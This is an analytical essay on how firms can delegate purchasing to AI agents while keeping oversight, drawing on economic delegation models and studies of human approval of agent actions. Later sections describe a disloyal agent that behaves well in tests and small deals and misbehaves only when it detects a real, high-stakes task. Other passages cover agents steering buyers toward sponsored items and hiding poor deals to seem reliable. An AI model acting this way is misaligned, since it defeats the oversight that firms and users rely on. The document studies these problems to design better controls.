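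Sharing ownership can have a similar effect. Suppose two equal partners replace the single principal in the example where congruence is 0.8 and *c* = 1.2. Each does her own research but gets only half the benefit, so each leaves some of the research to the other. The chance that at least one owner is informed drops from 50% to 28%, and the agent's chance of deciding rises from 25% to 52%. With other cost formulas, two partners may check more than a single principal does. If the partners want different things, the agent may be able to play them off against each other, or may face two possible vetoes instead of one.

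Urgency also favours the agent. Suppose a deal is useful only until a fixed date, so each day of delay loses a day's benefit. Suppose also that the firm has about a 10% chance per day of discovering which deal is best. Under Aghion and Tirole's condition, with a congruence of 0.8, the firm should sign at once if the deal has 40 days or less to run. With a congruence of 0.4, it should do so only if less than a week is left. An agent with a self-serving proposal might therefore present it late. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modelling it, and suggest that a late proposal could deserve extra scrutiny.

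A principal may also let a decision stand even when she knows another would suit her better. If she deals with many agents over a long time, a reputation for intervening only in important matters can be worth more to her than winning every small dispute. Unlike a principal who rubber-stamps decisions, she gives up some control with full knowledge of the case.

### When the agent keeps quiet

The agent may hold documents that would make the principal's research easier. Sharing them helps him if she then finds a project he also likes, and hurts him if she overrules a project he had found. Aghion and Tirole show that the agent gains from sharing a small piece of information only if *β* is greater than *e*.

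Suppose the documents would cut the principal's cost of checking from 2 to 1.2, and *β* equals *α*. With a congruence of 0.8, sharing them raises the agent's payoff from 0.48 to 0.53, so he hands them over. With a congruence of 0.4, sharing lowers his payoff from 0.35 to 0.33, so he keeps them. The principal would prefer the opposite in both cases because, as the earlier table shows, a lower cost of checking hurts her when their interests are close and helps her when they are not.

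An agent who holds the right to decide never loses by sharing what he knows with the principal, because she can't use the information to overrule him. She may also find a good project when his own research fails. Keeping the last word can therefore deprive a principal of some of the information she needs to decide well. A firm avoids part of this problem if its own software records what its AI buyer reads.

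### Let it act, then reverse the costly mistakes

Contingent delegation, as Aghion and Tirole call it, is a middle course between approving each deal and giving the agent full freedom. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can review the decision afterwards and reverse it at a cost. She will reverse it only when the mistake costs more than the reversal.

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year, and 40 of them are not what the firm would have chosen. Thirty of these lose the firm $300 each, and ten lose it $4,000 each. The firm's reviews catch half of each kind, and cancelling a signed contract costs $1,000.

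| Arrangement | Purchases the firm overrules | Total loss from unwanted purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0 | $49,000 |
| Act first, reverse later | 5 | $34,000 |
| Approval before each deal | 20 | $24,500 |

The firm loses $9,500 less by approving purchases in advance than by reversing bad ones afterward, but approval holds up all 200 purchases. If each delay costs more than $47.50, the firm does better to let the agent act and then cancel the worst deals. Under reversal, a human agent would also have more reason to work hard, since the firm would overrule 5 of his choices a year instead of 20.

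Some actions can't be undone at any price, such as telling a supplier the most the firm will pay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back consequential actions may be impossible, and that agents may act too fast for anyone to stop them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends both confirmation before high-impact actions and an undo function wherever one is feasible. It adds that software should hold back only the steps that depend on the pending approval and let the agent continue with the rest. Otherwise, the delays give the firm a reason to review less. For the service contract, the agent might sign anything with free cancellation, ask before committing the firm for three years, and keep collecting quotes while it waits.

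Easy reversal can also keep a principal from learning whether an agent is trustworthy. *Transferable control* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 2003) studies a principal who lets an agent handle a small decision to find out whether she can trust him with a bigger project. If she can take back control at any moment, a disloyal agent knows that a selfish choice would gain him nothing, so he behaves well and she learns nothing about him. The small decision is a real test only if he keeps control of it for a while.

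### If the risk of being overruled makes no difference

Much of the case for leaving a human agent alone is that he then takes more initiative. An AI agent may read the same number of quotes however likely the firm is to overrule it. In the example with a congruence of 0.8, suppose the agent's chance of learning stays at 50% when the principal's cost of checking rises from 1.2 to 2. Her payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.49 instead of rising to 0.69. She still saves 0.06 on research, but she loses 0.12 because the agent decides more often and works no harder.

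With a fixed *e*, her payoff is

*αe* + (1 − *αe*)²/(2*c*),

which always falls as checking gets harder. Being too busy to interfere no longer has any advantage. Nor does giving up the right to decide, because the principal loses the chance to correct the agent and gets no extra effort in return. That chance may be worth very little, though. If the agent always finds its favourite project and *c* is 2, keeping the right to overrule adds 0.01 to the principal's payoff at a congruence of 0.8, and 0.09 at 0.4. A firm whose agent is well informed and close to its own interests can therefore stop reviewing routine purchases and lose almost nothing.

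Promises of money in a prompt do not seem to make models work harder. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found no detectable effect on 23 models in eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Meincke and colleagues and Su found similar results. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes such wording from binding incentives, which change the rewards in the task itself, for example by subtracting an expected penalty in a bargaining game.

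Models can respond to rewards of that kind. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models choose between a sure reward and paying to uncover a danger that threatened another agent, varying the cost and the model's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when it would come out slightly ahead and never paid when it would end up slightly worse off. Claude Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where paying left it worse off, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly.

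Nobody could overrule the models in Malenfant's game, so it does not show how they would react to a principal who might overrule them. But it suggests that some of them would do less research if their instructions stated that rejected proposals earn nothing. A firm does not need to write such a rule, since it can require the agent to read every quote.

### Whoever writes the menu

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal can pick any project she likes, but a firm reviewing an AI buyer's proposal can often only sign or refuse. This gives the agent power even over a firm that knows exactly what it needs.

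Suppose the right contract costs $13,000, and if the firm refuses the agent's proposal, its old $10,000 contract renews. The firm will accept anything up to $16,000, because a contract that is $3,000 too large is no worse for it than one that is $3,000 too small. An agent that prefers a contract $1,000 too large proposes $14,000 and gets it. One that prefers a contract at least $3,000 too large proposes $16,000, which leaves the firm no better off than if it had refused. With no contract to fall back on, the firm would accept up to $26,000. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) traces the study of this proposal power to Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 work, and adds that a proposer nearly always tries to persuade the other side as well.

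A committee may be even easier to steer. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study a group that votes on a series of proposals, each against the outcome of the previous vote. They show that, in settings such as dividing a budget, the person who makes the proposals always gets her favourite outcome, even if the voters see what she is doing. The result depends on the voters disagreeing with one another, so it does not carry over to a single owner.

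Park argued in March 2026 that an AI system can gain real authority when it proposes both the options and the terms in which managers weigh them. The managers may then keep the formal right to sign off but have little control. Some of that control may rest with the company that trained the model, because the training limits what the system will recommend and the firm using it can't change that training. Park's experiments measured how readily models change their recommendations, so they support the point about training better than the point about managers.

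As a historical precedent, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 so that he could make every decision himself. He could not read everything the provinces sent him, so secretaries came to attach a draft reply to each document, which the emperor could approve or rewrite. Rewriting meant working the matter out from the beginning, so the draft usually became the decision. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the court officials who carried documents to the emperor gained power by choosing which ones he saw first.

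*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) offers more direct evidence. In the study, 2,012 shoppers each made their own final choice of an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22% |
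| AI chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% |
| AI chat with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| AI chat with instructions to promote them and hide it | 41% |

What the AI wrote about the books had a large effect, while changing their order did little. Without a warning, fewer than a quarter of the people the AI tried to persuade noticed any steering. The choice of a novel is easy to influence because many books will do and a poor choice does little harm. A firm that knows it needs repairs within four hours should be harder to sway on that point, though perhaps not on the choice between two suppliers that both offer four-hour repairs.

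The labels barely helped, so a firm probably can't protect itself just by warning its staff that the agent may be biased. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for meaningful approval, under which the person must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation. For a purchase, she also needs a way to get options the agent left out, such as a few of the quotes it rejected. The firm could also let her send back her own figure, so that when she knows $13,000 is right, she can ask for that instead of settling for $16,000.

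## Do people stop checking their agents?

The right to inspect rejected quotes and send back a different figure protects a firm only if someone uses it. The best evidence on whether people keep checking comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could switch on full auto-approval.

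### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

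These figures could mean that people check less as they get used to the agent, or that they check differently, which is the reading Anthropic favours. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the second reading. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who cares about the plan but not about each command can sensibly stop approving commands. However, users who make the plan may still not check that the agent followed it.

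Interruptions are also only a rough measure of how closely people watch their agents. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The data therefore show that many people stop approving each step, but not that they watch carefully instead. Among companies that build their own products on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

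### What an approval rate can show

People who still get permission requests nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But a good agent would earn a high approval rate too. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 orders and the reviewer refuses 30 of them:

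| Bad orders among the 1,000 | How the reviewer chooses the 30 refusals | Approval rate | Bad orders that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reads everything and refuses every bad order | 97% | 0 |
| 100 | Spots 30 of the bad orders | 97% | 70 |
| 100 | Refuses 30 orders at random | 97% | about 97 |

The firm needs to know what share of bad orders the reviewer catches, and it can't work that out from the approval rate. A run of approvals doesn't prove that she trusts the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

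Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a user objects to 3% of steps, independently of one another, a 16-step plan has about a 39% chance of containing at least one she would refuse. She would then reject plans about as often as real users do, without checking them any more carefully than single requests. People may also treat a plan as a draft and expect to revise it.

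### Tests with planted mistakes

Researchers can directly measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes by planting one. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. 13.6% of them refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

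An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. That may have made them more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of this bias, or none, when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An owner spending her own money may therefore check her agent better than Anthropic's testers did. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it was about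 to make the default for many of its customers.

People with some skill in the task can miss mistakes too. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who knew Python worked with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. They missed 43 of the 71 defects, and for 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it.

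The closest test to everyday purchasing is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still let the assistant buy the insurance 35% of the time and the lounge pass 32% of the time. They blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested actions, far more than the coding testers caught, but their job was easier because they had only 18 requests to review, all in plain language.

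Reviewers may also fail to see what the agent left out. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people supervise Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on sites with manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes. Compared with people who used the sites alone, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. Supervisors almost always checked when the agent asked them to confirm an order, but several looked only at the product it had picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". A firm that checks a service contract this way might confirm that the contract is sound without learning that another supplier offered the same cover for $2,000 less.

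### Why a bad bargain is harder to notice

The best data on how people use agents come from coding, where mistakes tend to show sooner than in a negotiation because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that people in other fields may be slower to move from approving an agent's actions to watching them.

An overpriced service contract gives no such signal, because the supplier still repairs the machines and the invoice matches the order. Project Deal participants with weaker agents did not notice that their deals were worse. The rise in interruptions among programmers is therefore weak evidence that people would step in when an agent bargains badly. None of the experiments above involved haggling over a price, so they can't show how often a reviewer would catch an agent that overpays.

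*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people who rely on automation for a long time can lose the skills they need to oversee it. A manager who hasn't compared quotes for three years may no longer know what a fair price is.

### Better approval requests

A firm can help its reviewers by showing them more of what matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about email, documents and procurement. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a report that, several steps earlier, it filled with raw invoice data. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless on its own. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of request:

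| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the last format reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

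Fuller requests also make people more cautious about good proposals. Suppose a firm reviews 200 purchases a year, 40 of them bad. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the consequence format would stop about 12 more bad purchases, hold up about 9 more good ones, and add 56 minutes of reading. If only 4 of the 200 were bad, it would stop about one more bad purchase and hold up about 11 more good ones. Fuller requests are therefore most useful where mistakes are common or expensive. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers unusually alert, and 12 decisions are too few to show whether the benefit lasts once people get tired.

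### Fewer requests, or a whole plan

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of them. It argues that excessive, uninformative permission requests drive users to allow everything. Asking less often seems an obvious way to reduce this fatigue.

Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea that fewer requests alone make people more careful. For one group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 requests. A third group set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this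 third group separately, so its result is less reliable. The cut from 18 requests to 10 was also modest, and a cut from hundreds to ten might help more.

The timing of requests also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time people spend checking and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. People save time by catching mistakes before the agent builds on them. A firm could similarly check which service package its agent has chosen before the agent spends a week negotiating the price.

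Asking people to approve a plan means fewer requests and lets them check the agent's work early. Anthropic introduced plan review partly because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, according to its *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by card. Getting involved helped people repair flawed plans, but it didn't help them judge when to trust the agent, and plausible plans misled them. In some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its plans were probably cruder than those of a current model. A purchasing plan can settle the package, the budget and the list of suppliers, but the firm still has to check the price the agent eventually negotiates.

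### Audits and alerts

Random audits have a good rationale but little direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose agent sometimes made a mistake that the supplied tests revealed. In the task immediately after such a failure, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that extra vigilance after a failure can fade quickly.

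The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. A firm could try something similar by occasionally planting a bad order, blocking it from reaching the supplier, and telling the reviewer afterwards whether she caught it. This would at least measure her catch rate. To look for overpayment, the firm could pick a few completed purchases at random and get fresh quotes for them.

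Automatic alerts have the strongest results, though only for dangerous actions by coding agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the later experiment.

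Anthropic's check looks for destructive or irreversible actions, and overpaying by $2,000 for a contract is neither unusual nor destructive. A firm would need its own triggers, such as a new supplier, a term longer than a year, or a price more than 10% above a reference quote. An agent that always paid 8% too much would never trigger the price alert, but an audit with fresh quotes could reveal the pattern. The usefulness of alerts also depends on how people respond to them, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions the model passed on to them. If a firm never wants to buy something, its payment software should refuse the order without asking anyone to approve it.

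## Should an agent's discretion grow with its track record?

Payment software that refuses certain orders applies the same rules to an agent with 1,000 good purchases as to a new one. A firm might want to give the experienced agent more discretion for two reasons. Its record may be evidence that it is reliable, which is probably why programmers switch on auto-approval after many sessions. The firm may also want to offer more freedom later as a reward for behaving well now, but this reason applies only if the agent responds to the prospect of more freedom.

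### How many clean deals are enough?

Suppose reviewing each deal takes $30 worth of an employee's time, and a breach of the firm's instructions would cost $10,000. Skipping the review saves money if the agent commits a breach in fewer than 0.3% of deals, because 0.3% of $10,000 is $30.

If the agent's true breach rate is *p*, the chance of *n* deals in a row without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, the firm can rule out, with 95% confidence, any breach rate that would have made the run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. The agent needs about 1,000 deals without a breach to bring this limit down to 0.3%.

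| Cost of a breach | Breach rate at which review stops paying | Clean deals needed | Time at 200 deals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 10% | about 30 | 2 months |
| $1,000 | 3% | about 100 | 6 months |
| $10,000 | 0.3% | about 1,000 | 5 years |
| $50,000 | 0.06% | about 5,000 | 25 years |

A firm that buys one service contract a year will never collect a record this long. A firm could settle for less certainty. If it cares only about its average result and starts out thinking every breach rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, its estimate of the breach rate after *n* clean deals is 1/(*n* + 2). That estimate drops below 0.3% after about 330 deals, which would still take more than a year and a half for a firm that makes 200 purchases a year.

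Reviewers miss many breaches, but this doesn't change the figure of 1,000. If the reviewer catches only half of them, a clean record is half as informative, but reviewing is also worth half as much, so the two effects cancel out. The firm loses more money than it realises, both before and after it stops reviewing.

### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that deals are independent. If the agent's behaviour instead depends entirely on the supplier, because some suppliers plant instructions in their messages and others don't, then 1,000 deals with 20 suppliers amount to only 20 observations. The firm can then be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of suppliers would cause a breach.

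It also assumes that the agent stays the same. Few firms will use one version of a model for the five years it takes to make 1,000 purchases. After an update, the firm can still draw on the old version's record. Suppose the old version committed a breach in 0.1% of deals, and the firm sees a 10% chance that the new one does so in 5%. The expected breach rate is then 0.59%, so the firm should go back to reviewing every deal. But 20 clean deals are enough to bring the expected rate back under 0.3%, because an agent with a 5% breach rate would soon commit a breach. A smaller deterioration would take longer to detect.

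An agent's record in one kind of deal may also be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. Ordering printer paper 1,000 times, for example, doesn't test whether an agent would notice an automatic renewal clause.

The most serious problem is an agent that behaves well only while the stakes are small. Suppose the firm thinks an agent is 5% likely to be disloyal. If a disloyal agent would commit a breach in 1% of small deals, 300 clean deals reduce that probability to about 0.3%. If a disloyal agent would wait for a large deal to commit a breach, the probability stays at 5% after any number of small deals, because loyal and disloyal agents produce the same record.

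Even a firm with good reason to stop reviewing every deal needs a way to notice if the agent gets worse. If the firm checks one deal in ten at random and has no other way to discover breaches, it will miss nine on average before it catches the first. At $10,000 per breach, those nine cost $90,000. Occasional checks are too slow to be the main protection against breaches this expensive.

### Tests that look like real work

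An agent that waits for a real opportunity to misbehave would pass any test it could recognise. Chen and colleagues study a principal who can't restrict what the agent does or punish it, but can decide whether to put it to work. She first runs a series of simulated tasks and erases the agent's memory after each, so it never knows whether the current task is real. In the simplest version, she gives it the real task only if it behaved well in every test.

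A disloyal agent then has a dilemma. If it always misbehaves, it never gets the real task. If it always behaves well, it gets the task but wastes it. Its best policy is to behave well some of the time. Suppose misbehaving in the real task is worth *R* to it, while behaving well there costs it 1. With *N* tests, it does best to behave well with probability

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1),

and it passes all the tests with probability *p* to the power *N*:

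| What misbehaving is worth to the agent, *R* | Passes 1 test | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.04% | Practically never |
| 9 | 45% | 13% | 0.001% |
| 99 | 49.5% | 35% | 14% |

More tests make the agent more careful in each one, but they also give it more chances to fail, and the second effect is always larger.

When the agent has a lot to gain, the firm may do better to use it than to screen it out. In the earlier example, a loyal agent saves the firm $500 and a disloyal one costs it $10,000. If *R* is 99, the firm can run very many tests and accept any agent that behaves well in just under 99% of them. A disloyal agent will aim for that share. Since it can't tell the real task from a test, it also behaves well in the real task about 99% of the time, and the firm gains $395 on average.

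Unlike screening, this second method requires commitment. If the firm accepted a disloyal agent whenever that was profitable, the agent would have no reason to behave well in the tests.

Erasing an AI buyer's memory is awkward if its memory of past purchases is part of its value. The firm could instead copy the agent, memory included, and test the copies. Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers everything but doesn't know how many tests to expect. The firm might draw a random number from 0 to 99 and run that many tests before assigning real work. A disloyal agent then does best to misbehave on its first task, which is real only 1% of the time. But the firm has to stick to the number it draws, even if it draws 0 and must use an untested agent. Without that commitment, testing an agent with a full memory doesn't help the firm in their model.

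The agent may also pick up clues about whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the agent might see in the real task also appears regularly in tests. An agent that suspects most tests will still give itself away eventually if some of them look real enough. But if a clue appears only in real purchases, such as a confirmation from the firm's actual bank, the agent could behave well until it saw that clue, and screening would fail. The firm should withhold such details until the agent has made its decision.

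Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the harm a disloyal AI can do in a single decision, and they describe this approach as complementary to these tests. A small firm would probably find the limits easier to use than the tests, because a convincing mock supplier needs a website, prices and someone to answer the agent's messages.

### Freedom as a reward

Economists who study freedom as a reward usually assume that a boss can't tie pay to results and can always change her mind after giving a subordinate authority. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) call such authority "loaned, not owned" and ask when the arrangement can last.

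In one version of their model, the boss promises to approve every project the subordinate proposes, even those she can see will hurt her. The promise makes him search harder for projects. Suppose it is worth $5,000 a year to the two of them together, and they can divide this gain through his salary. At an interest rate of 10%, the promise is worth $50,000 in total. She will keep it only if the worst project he might propose would cost her less than that. A job with an occasional disaster may therefore be impossible to delegate in this way, even if delegating it would be better on average.

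In another version, the boss learns only afterwards whether a project was good for her. She trusts the subordinate to propose only good projects, and permanently stops trusting him after the first bad one. The threat of losing her trust is effective if she would then reject everything he proposed. It is much weaker if his proposals are good enough on average that she would keep approving them anyway. The firm with the service contract is in this weaker position. Even with full freedom, an agent that leans $1,000 high is better than a fixed order, so the firm's threat to stop using it is not very credible.

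In both versions, the subordinate's discretion stays the same until somebody breaks the agreement. Alonso and Matouschek also find that the best arrangement does not change over time. Since each of their agents serves only once, none can earn more freedom later.

*Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) models a biased agent whose discretion changes with his results. The agent privately knows which projects are available. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017) explains that the manager promises him more say over later projects if his recommendation turns out well for the firm, and less if it doesn't. His power rises and falls until the promises add up to all the power or none, after which it no longer changes.

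A game of chance roughly shows why this happens. Suppose an agent starts with 5 points out of 10, gains one for each good result and loses one for each bad result, with good and bad results equally likely. It will reach 0 or 10 after 25 rounds on average, with an even chance of each. Two equally good agents can therefore end up at opposite extremes through luck alone. Li and colleagues use a more careful version of this argument to explain why similar firms organise themselves differently and continue to perform differently.

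Kellogg Insight applies the model to the mail-order catalogue of Sears, an American retailer. The catalogue had once brought in much of the company's revenue, and its division gained more power every year. By the early 1990s it was losing a lot of money, but management could no longer overrule the division. According to the model, handing over that much power could have been sensible at the start, because a company can't motivate anyone with promises of power if it breaks them. The manager should delay the final reward as long as possible, since she has no influence left once she has given it.

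In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) find instead that the agent inevitably loses autonomy. Their agent wants to adopt every project it sees, good or bad. The principal rewards it for turning down a bad project today by letting it adopt a bad one later. Since the agent would rather have a project now, the promised reward must grow the longer it is delayed. At 10% interest, an agent that gives up one project today must be promised 1.1 projects next year or 1.21 the year after. The principal can't credibly promise to honour these growing commitments forever, and the organisation ends up adopting fewer projects, with a higher average return. In the 2020 journal version, the principal can only choose each period whether to delegate or freeze all projects.

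An agent's results may also reveal more about the project than about the agent. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies an agent that tries something new and wants to continue longer than the principal does. The best rule stops the experiment once the outlook is poor enough, and Guo shows that this rule works like a sliding deadline.

For example, suppose a firm lets its agent try a new online marketplace. A good marketplace produces a bargain every 5 weeks on average and a poor one every 20 weeks, and the firm thinks both equally likely. It requires the agent to stop once the chance that the marketplace is good falls to 20%. With no bargains, that happens after about nine weeks. Each bargain quadruples the odds that the marketplace is good, which extends the deadline by about nine weeks. An agent that privately doubts the marketplace will stop before the deadline anyway,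 so the rule restricts only optimistic agents.

Discretion can also grow for reasons unrelated to a good record. *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations* (Carbonara, 1999) models subordinates who learn by doing. A young employee works hard even with little authority because the skills learned will be useful for years. Near the end of a career this incentive fades, and the boss has to delegate more to keep the employee working.

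| Model | What happens to discretion | What the agent must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, when the boss learns results later | Stays constant, but ends for good after a breach | It values future authority more than one selfish project |
| Alonso and Matouschek | Stays constant | It knows how the principal treated earlier agents |
| Li and colleagues | Rises and falls, then settles at full or none | It gives up favourite projects now for more power later |
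| Lipnowski and Ramos | Shrinks in the end | It gives up a project now for the chance of another later |
| Guo | Each success extends it; without success it ends | It wants to experiment for too long |
| Carbonara | Widens | It improves with practice and cares about its later career |

### Can future freedom reward an AI agent?

Payment software can enforce Guo's deadline, so the deadline would work even for an AI agent that has no interest in its own future. The models that use freedom as a reward work only if the agent will give something up now to have more choice later.

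An AI agent can choose what to signal to a user based on what it expects to earn from delegation now and later, if its prompt gives it that goal. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent sent a user a high or a low signal, and its prompt told it to value what it would earn from delegation in this round and the next. Before choosing, it had to state the earnings it expected in both rounds after each signal. In 1,253 of its 3,999 valid answers, the expected earnings were exactly equal for the two signals. In the rest, it chose the signal with the higher expected earnings 95% of the time, and it always did so when the difference was large.

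This shows only that the agent acted consistently with its own forecasts. The forecasts may still have been wrong, and an agent without such a prompt may not care about future delegation. A firm could add the prompt, but that would give the agent a reason to look more reliable than it is, for instance by hiding a poor deal. Since software can enforce the limit directly, it seems unwise to make an agent want power just so the firm can reward it with more.

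The reward may also come too late. A promise of more freedom after 1,000 deals has little effect on a model that the firm will replace after 200, even if the model would respond to a reward it could reach.

Future business can, however, reward the company that supplies the agent. Suppose the supplier earns $240 a year from the firm, which makes the account worth $2,400 at 10% interest. If the firm is sure to find out, a secret $1,000 commission for steering one service contract is not worth losing the account. But if the firm would notice only one such case in ten, the supplier's expected loss is only $240, so it gains by taking the commission. To use this kind of reward, a firm therefore has to check its purchases well enough to notice steering.

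### Budgets that last for several deals

A quota limits how often an agent may do something but lets the agent choose when. It can control the agent over time without relying on a track record or a promise of future freedom.

Suppose a firm places one order a month for ten months and can add priority support to each order for $600. The support's value each month is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000, independent of other months. The firm wants the support only when it is worth more than $600. The agent sees the value each month but always prefers to buy the support.

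| Rule | Firm's average gain over ten months |
|---|---|
| The agent decides freely and always buys support | −$1,000 |
| No priority support | $0 |
| Exactly four purchases, and the agent learns each month's need as it comes | $546 |
| Exactly four purchases, and the agent knows all ten needs at the start | $691 |
| The firm knows every need and decides for itself | $800 |

The agent has only four purchases to make, so it saves them for the months when the firm needs support most. In the first month, for example, it buys support only if the support is worth more than $584. The agent's bias no longer matters, as with the fixed total for two service contracts.

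Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, derives delegation rules for a principal who doesn't know the agent's preferences and judges each rule by its worst case. Under the best rules, all the types of agent in the model behave identically, as if they shared the principal's preferences. Such a rule may set a budget or a quota, or ask the agent to rank the decisions. A firm with a new AI buyer could use one without waiting for a long record, which is a considerable advantage.

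The quota still works only if the agent would rather use its four purchases well than badly. A hostile agent would buy support in the months when it was least useful, which would lose the firm about $1,350 on average, a worse result than buying support every month.

An impatient agent would also use up its quota too early. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) handles this by counting later uses for less. At 10% interest, a use today would count as 1 and a use next year as about 0.91, so the agent would gain nothing by buying early. An AI buyer may not be impatient, but the firm can find out by checking whether the quota tends to run out in the first few months.

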